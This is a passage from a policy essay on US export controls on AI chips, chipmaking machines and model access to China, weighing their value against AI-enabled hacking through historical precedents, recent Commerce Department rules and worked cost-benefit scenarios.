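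Defenders in other countries would also lose something if a restriction slowed the development of Chinese open-weight models. A company in Nairobi might prefer to run such a model on its own computers rather than send confidential code to an American provider. Huang has a point, although PHP is a poor example because its maintainers got help from closed American models through programmes that OpenAI and others had set up. Similar programmes could reach more defenders abroad without giving everyone the weights. They would currently do little for Chinese defenders, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

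### Speed limits on supercomputers

During the Cold War and for some time after it, the United States restricted exports of fast general-purpose computers, partly because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons. Officials rated each computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. China and Russia were in the third, where a military buyer needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS and a civilian buyer for anything above 7,000.

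The limit on computer speed went out of date almost immediately. In a 1999 Apple television advertisement, tanks surrounded the new Power Mac G4 desktop computer because it was fast enough to fall under the controls. By early 2002 the limit for countries like China had reached 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the military limit of six years earlier. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several computers that were each below it. In 2000 auditors for the US Congress called the system ineffective, largely because it was based on the speed of individual machines.

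Distinguishing civilian from military buyers required knowing who the buyers were. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to a Russian laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Congress then required officials to visit buyers in third-tier countries after each delivery of a fast computer. The officials could confirm that the computer was still there, but not what the buyer had used it to calculate.

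In 1995, the computer scientist Seymour Goodman and two colleagues proposed that a limit on the speed of exported computers makes sense only if some important military task needs a faster computer than buyers can easily get elsewhere. Once ordinary computers are fast enough for the task, the limit no longer serves its purpose, and raising it a little each year won't help. Nuclear weapons design was already a doubtful reason for a limit, because American scientists had designed hydrogen bombs on computers much slower than a 1990s desktop.

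This is a better precedent for AI chips than uranium is. The products are of the same kind, they improve quickly, and customers can link them together. American officials have also repeated some of the mistakes. Their 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, so Nvidia made the H800, a chip with slower connections, for China. Officials closed that gap a year later. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, whose quality surprised many people.

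The 1990s limits on supercomputers failed mainly because mass-produced processors caught up with supercomputers. They haven't caught up with data-centre chips, so a limit on AI chips could stay useful for longer. For hacking, though, the result of Goodman's test is mixed, because training a leading model still takes more chips than most buyers can get, but running a few attacks doesn't.

### Encryption as a munition

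Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it could hide a foreign government's messages from American spies. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were short, often 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

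The rule was hard to enforce because encryption software is information. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. During the investigation, his supporters published PGP's source code as a book, which the rules didn't stop anyone from exporting, and readers overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

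US limits on encryption exports did much of their harm to defenders. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and one with weak encryption to foreigners. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message from the weak version in about eight days. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption everywhere, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and his administration lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

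Many websites kept supporting the weak encryption for old customers after the United States largely abandoned the policy. Fifteen years later, in 2015, researchers discovered two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern browsers and servers into using it, so the policy was still making Americans less safe.

Encryption is a poor precedent for chips, because an H100 can't be copied the way PGP's source code was, by printing it in a book and scanning it back in. It is a much better precedent for model weights. A ban on exporting the weights of a hacking model would face the same problem as the controls on PGP once anyone put the file online, although a company that has kept its weights secret has more to protect than Zimmermann did.

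In August 2025, Nvidia argued against building remote off switches into its chips and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The Clinton administration promoted this encryption chip in 1993, and it gave the government a way to read people's messages. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. Nvidia has an interest in avoiding such requirements, but hackers might also be able to use a switch built for Washington to disable chips in China, and could then shut down a hospital's chips in Ohio. A simple ban on sales doesn't carry that risk because it doesn't require a switch in the chip.

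### The rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, including the United States but not China, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 it added a rule on intrusion software, which gets around a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. European companies had been selling such tools to repressive governments, which used them to spy on activists and journalists.

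The drafters tried to avoid controlling every piece of malicious code, so they left out intrusion software itself and controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, along with the technology for developing it. The control on technology was the main problem, because developing intrusion software includes explaining how to exploit a flaw, which researchers also do when they report one.

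In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft of the American version, which went further than many researchers had expected. It proposed a general policy of refusing licences for products with zero-day capabilities. Security companies objected that they might need licences to share details of a flaw with a foreign customer, or even with their own staff abroad. The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft within months.

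The PHP case shows what they were worried about. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had to send detailed attacks to a scattered group of volunteers and contractors, then bring in distributors and hosting companies. Under the 2015 draft, some of those exchanges might have needed a licence, and waiting several weeks for one would have used up much of the defenders' ten weeks.

American negotiators went back to Wassenaar with technical experts, including Moussouris. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. The United States introduced its own rule in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work. The rule kept tighter limits on governments of concern, including China's. The exception also doesn't apply when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to break into a system without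 the owner's permission.

The final version of the rule was better because it was based on what people were doing and whom they were dealing with. The first version tried to identify dangerous technology by describing it, but a good description of an attack tool also fits a defender's tool. The rule still depends on governments' willingness to use it. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence under the new controls and revoked it only in 2016, after a hacker had exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments.

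This is a much closer precedent than uranium for AI models and the flaws they find. It is harder to apply to chips, because a rule about products specially designed for hacking would not cover an H200. But the condition about what an exporter knows would work for chips. A company that learns its customer is breaking into other people's computers can refuse the next shipment, even though it sells the same chips to hospitals.

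## When cyber capability is enough to justify a restriction

Refusing chips to a customer known to be hacking is easy to justify. Most buyers aren't, so officials have to judge whether what a buyer might do is reason enough to refuse. Congress set out what they should consider in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### What American law requires

The Act's *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code allows export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for certain aims. These include significantly furthering American foreign policy and restricting goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential.

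The Act's purposes include preventing the use of goods in activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure, which would cover a cyberattack on a power grid. They don't specifically include preventing hacking to spy on companies, so officials worried about that would have to rely on a broader purpose, such as foreign policy.

Congress also wrote that controls work best when several countries adopt them, and that American controls on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. Officials have to keep checking whether the controls are damaging American leadership in science and manufacturing.

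For emerging technologies, another section of the U.S. Code requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its January 2026 chip rule under the Act's more general powers, but these factors make sense for chips too.

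The bureau's regulations also contain a test for whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, four things must be true:

- The country can actually get the item, either by making it or by buying it.
- The source is not American.
- The quality is comparable.
- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.

If the evidence supports all four, the bureau recommends that the Commerce Secretary make a formal finding of foreign availability under the federal regulations in the eCFR.

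Huang's objection that China can make AI chips itself addresses the first two conditions, since the Huawei 910C comes from a Chinese company and China can get it. But the 910C is much slower than the H200, and Huawei probably can't make enough 910Cs to make up the difference, so the H200 probably fails the test for now. It could pass by 2030 if Chinese factories expand quickly.

People outside the government would find these standards hard to enforce, because the Act exempts export rules from the usual requirements for public notice and comment and from most court review. The standards serve mainly as a guide for officials and as a basis for Congress to question them.

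### The January rule on H200 sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China for a 25% fee. The decision also covered AMD's MI325X chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. The bureau now considers each application on its merits, whereas it had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales.

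The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The policy also sets a limit on memory bandwidth, or how quickly the chip can exchange data with its memory.

The seller must have a laboratory test the chips and must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for their chips. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

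The bureau explains the rule as a way to keep the United States ahead and American customers supplied, and doesn't mention hacking. The 50% limit, for example, depends on how many chips Americans buy, not on what Chinese buyers could do with the chips they receive. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, which is the higher estimate of the number needed to train a model like Mythos in three months.

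The rule also left an odd gap. A Chinese company could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai with some hope of approval. The bureau would normally refuse it the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but the company needed no licence to rent them from somebody else's data centre there.

Renting was exempt because the bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and had confirmed this in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

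### The November rule on overseas data centres

The bureau closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies or to companies based in other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the rule controls deliveries of chips, the bureau didn't have to start treating remote computing as an export.

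Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that starts serving them later also needs a licence.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports.

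Hacking is one of the stated reasons for this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that rented chips could train and run AI models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", along with weapons development, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The passage doesn't estimate how much compute any of these would take.

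The licensing threshold suggests that officials were thinking mostly about training. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre can provide up to 12 million TPP to the restricted companies before serving them triggers a licence requirement. That is about 760 H200s. By the estimates used earlier, that many chips would take more than 15 years to train a model like Claude Opus 4. But an attacker with a good enough model could use them to run roughly 12,000 to 110,000 attacks a year like those on AISI's Zero Energy range.

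The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected data centres without crossing it. This arrangement would work well for hacking, because separate attacks don't need to share anything, though it would be a poor way to train a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

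Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are also exempt, because officials reasoned that they don't pose the same threat. The recommendations don't, but the same chips could run a hacking model overnight, and it isn't obvious who would notice.

The rule formally repealed most of an unenforced regulation from the Biden administration, including its control on exporting model weights. For somebody worried about hacking, this is strange, because the rule makes it harder to rent the chips that train a dangerous model while removing a control on the model itself. American developers still have commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret, but those reasons don't guarantee good security.

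### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

The bureau announced the rule a few days after 12 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

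The scandal may have affected the timing, but it probably wasn't the origin of the rule, which Wiley calls "long-awaited". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The bureau normally writes its own rules.

For chip policy, the important question about Megaspeed is who ended up using the chips. A seller can deliver to a company in Singapore without knowing who that company's customers are. The November rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who owns them. Huang was back at Nvidia within two weeks. The affair is a reason to check his factual claims about China carefully, but it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

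### Named buyers and bills in Congress

The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Anyone who wants to send them controlled American goods needs a licence, which the bureau often refuses. Hacking has been enough to put companies on the list. In November 2021 the bureau added the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru because foreign governments had used their tools against journalists and activists, among others.

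That decision was fairly easy because the companies' business was selling hacking tools. AI developers are harder to judge. In January 2025 the bureau added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, saying its research helped to modernise China's armed forces. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was only months behind American models at hacking. The listing may have slowed the company, but it didn't stop it from building a model with that capability.

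Several bills in Congress would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the bureau control remote access directly instead of through deliveries of chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block large chip sales, as it can with arms sales. None of these bills would define how much hacking capability justifies a restriction.

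### Five questions about a sale

Officials who want to restrict a sale because of hacking need answers to five questions:

1. How dangerous is the hacking capability?
2. How much would this sale add to it?
3. How easily could the buyer replace the chips?
4. Would defenders use the time gained by refusing?
5. What would the United States lose by refusing?

The 2018 Act covers most of this in some form, but its policy section doesn't require anyone to use the time a restriction gains. A government could follow the Act and delay a rival by six months without improving any hospital's software.

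The questions can be combined into a rough inequality. Refusing a sale is worthwhile if:

D × (B − A) > C

D is the number of months that refusing the sale delays the rival's new capability, assuming the rival replaces as many of the chips as it can. B is the harm a month of attacks would do before defenders have repaired their software, and A is the harm a month of attacks would do afterwards. C is the total cost of refusing.

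The inequality uses the difference between B and A because a delay usually postpones some attacks until after the repairs rather than preventing attacks altogether. If defenders do nothing, A equals B and the delay has no benefit, however dangerous the capability is. Further delay also adds no benefit once the repairs are finished.

Some people would value a delay more than this, because postponing harm has some value in itself, especially if an agreement with China or better safeguards might arrive in the meantime. Amodei also argues that a lead would let American companies slow down, which would be a benefit separate from patching. Anyone who accepts these arguments can add their value to the left-hand side, but should say how large it is.

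The numbers in this table are invented to show how the inequality works.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm before repairs (B) | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Monthly harm after repairs (A) | $0.5 billion | $8 billion |
| Delay if the buyer replaced nothing | 5 months | 5 months |
| Share of the delay lost to replacement | 60% | 90% |
| Remaining delay (D) | 2 months | 0.5 months |
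| Harm avoided | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of refusing (C) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Is refusing worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The capability in the second example is five times as dangerous, but the case for refusing the sale is weaker because the buyer can replace most of the chips and defenders repair very little. If defenders repaired enough to reduce the remaining harm to $5 billion a month, refusing would avoid $2.5 billion of harm and become worthwhile, even with the same chips and hacking model.

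The same arithmetic applies to rare disasters. The $10 billion a month in the second example could come from a 1% chance each month of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. A large enough disaster can outweigh almost any cost, but only if refusing the sale delays it and somebody uses the extra time.

Real estimates of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it may be more useful to ask how large the harm would have to be for a refusal to break even. Dividing the cost of the refusal by the delay in months gives the monthly harm that repairs would have to avoid. Officials can then judge whether that figure is believable. This is also a reasonable answer to Huang's demand that people be specific about the risk.

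### A large order from a Chinese AI developer

Suppose a Chinese AI developer with 200,000 chips as fast as the H200 wants to buy 100,000 more. At an assumed $30,000 each, the order is worth $3 billion, and the US government would take $750 million of that.

At the growth rates used earlier, refusing the order would delay the developer's next model by about two months if the developer couldn't replace any of the chips, or about three weeks if it could replace 60% of them.

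If the whole $3 billion is counted as lost, repairs would have to prevent about $1.5 billion of harm a month in the first case and $4.3 billion a month in the second. The second figure is equivalent to preventing an attack as damaging as NotPetya every ten weeks. That would be a lot, though Amodei fears a single attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The cost may be much lower than $3 billion, because Nvidia wouldn't have to make the chips or could sell them to someone else. If American customers were waiting for them, refusing the sale would cost the country very little. The January rule already blocks sales that would delay American orders, so the remaining sales should be the ones that are expensive to refuse, if sellers are honest about how long their customers are waiting.

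It also matters whether the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because criminals everywhere could then use them and do much more harm before vulnerabilities are fixed. Chinese buyers already have to promise to tell the US government before disclosing the weights of a model trained on these chips. Officials could ask for more, such as giving defenders access to the model a few months before anyone else.

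Of the three cases considered here, refusing a sale is easiest to defend in this one, because training benefits most from a large number of chips. The decision still isn't easy, and I would be more confident in a refusal if the government also had a plan for the three weeks or two months it gained.

### Renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose the same developer wants to rent 20,000 H200s from a Malaysian company instead. It could use them to train a model like Claude Opus 4 in about seven months. The order is far above the threshold of 760 H200s, so the data centre would need a licence under the November rule, and the bureau would review the application case by case.

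The data centre could cut the developer off at any time. This would stop an attacker who is running a hacking model, because the attacks need the chips for as long as they continue. But a developer that has finished training already has the model's weights, so cutting it off would achieve little.

A sensible licence might therefore let Chinese customers run existing models but not carry out large training runs. The data centre's operator would have to tell the two apart, and nobody has yet shown that this can be done when customers disguise their work. A simpler condition would limit how many linked chips any one customer can use at a time.

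Refusing also has different consequences here. Nvidia loses a sale, and a Malaysian company that may have built its data centre when renting to Chinese customers was legal loses business. Malaysia's government may then be less willing to help catch smugglers. Refusing might also push the developer towards Chinese hardware, which Huang wants to avoid.

### A small purchase by a university

Suppose a Chinese university wants 16 H200s for medical research. If it secretly gave all 16 to the developer with 200,000 chips, the developer's next model would arrive about 17 minutes sooner.

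The university could still use the chips for hacking, since 16 H200s have enough memory to run some very large open-weight models. But it could rent similar computing power from a Chinese cloud company, so refusing the sale would hardly reduce the danger. A refusal could also delay the medical research, at least until the university found other chips.

The university's identity matters more than the number of chips. Some Chinese universities do a lot of military research, and the Entity List includes several of them, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology. Refusing even a small order from a laboratory that trains military hackers would be reasonable. For an ordinary medical school, the best policy is probably to approve the sale quickly and record where the chips go.

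Officials need the record because small orders can add up. Ten thousand purchases of 16 chips would total 160,000 chips, more than the developer's whole order. An official who looked at each purchase separately would approve them all. A register of buyers would make it easier to notice if hundreds of customers claiming to be medical schools shared an address.

The January rule isn't well suited to such purchases, because it requires the same certificates and laboratory tests for 16 chips as for 100,000. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year, so it was presumably thinking of large orders.

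### Restricting chipmaking machines

Restricting the machines that make chips can also make it harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy. Based on Rhodium Group's figures and the earlier formula, and assuming strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be about six months longer if Chinese chip production grew slowly rather than quickly. Access to machines is an important factor in that growth, but not the only one.

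Restricting lithography machines also does less direct harm to civilians than restricting chips, because hospitals and universities don't buy the machines. The machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so their makers keep some influence after a sale. If Huang is right that China will soon make its own chips, that is a reason to restrict the machines more tightly.

The main drawback of restricting chipmaking equipment is that it works slowly. China already has many older machines, so refusing to sell it new ones does little about the chips it will make next year. The United States also depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment and would lose the sales. Restricting chip sales matters more for limiting hacking in 2027, but restricting equipment probably matters more by 2032.

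Selling China chips under conditions while withholding the machines would also resemble the nuclear trade, in which suppliers sell fuel but rarely enrichment plants.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks make it harder to replace chips with smuggled ones. They would be useful for a sale to a trustworthy buyer in a country with many smugglers, and would probably cost much less than refusing the sale.

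Location checks built into chips would not stop anyone from renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. The checks also can't show whether a chip is being used for hacking. They are best thought of as a way to enforce other conditions, and they can't help with smuggled chips that lack the feature.

### Controlling access to models

Better checks on the customers of American AI companies would deal directly with attacks like those hackers carried out with Claude in 2025, and would also make distillation harder. If Chhabra is right that distillation has shortened the United States' lead by six months or more, preventing it could gain more time than refusing the 100,000-chip order, and at a lower cost.

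Governments can also restrict access to models by nationality, as happened briefly in 2026 to foreign users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Such curbs can take effect much faster than chip restrictions, but they also cut off foreign companies that are using the models to repair their software. In terms of the inequality, they may delay both attackers and the repairs that make delaying attackers worthwhile. They may also push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, as the Lawfare article warned.

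It would be better to restrict the most dangerous abilities to customers, including foreign ones, whose identity and purpose the company has checked. A Brazilian bank that passed these checks could then use those abilities to search its own software for flaws. The checks wouldn't affect anyone running downloaded weights, so developers would also have to protect the weights of their best models from theft.

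### Agreements with China

Huang's alternative was for American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. The two governments tried something similar in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, which probably helped bring about the agreement.

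Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of American businesses afterwards, though the decline had started about a year earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In 2015 both countries had also endorsed a United Nations norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing for a future conflict. China denied it.

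Promises not to hack are hard to enforce because attacks are hard to trace. An agreement on large training runs would be easier to check, but it would require much more access than either government has been willing to give.

As part of the bargain, the United States could license more chips if China accepted inspections. This gives Washington a reason not to sell everything now, because it would have less to offer later.

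A narrower agreement might be more realistic. Both governments have some reason to delay publishing the weights of the most capable hacking models until defenders have had time to use them, because Chinese hospitals and companies are also vulnerable to criminals who download such models. Defenders who rely on open-weight models would need early access, but the agreement would be much easier to check than a promise not to hack, because anyone can see whether a company has published its weights.
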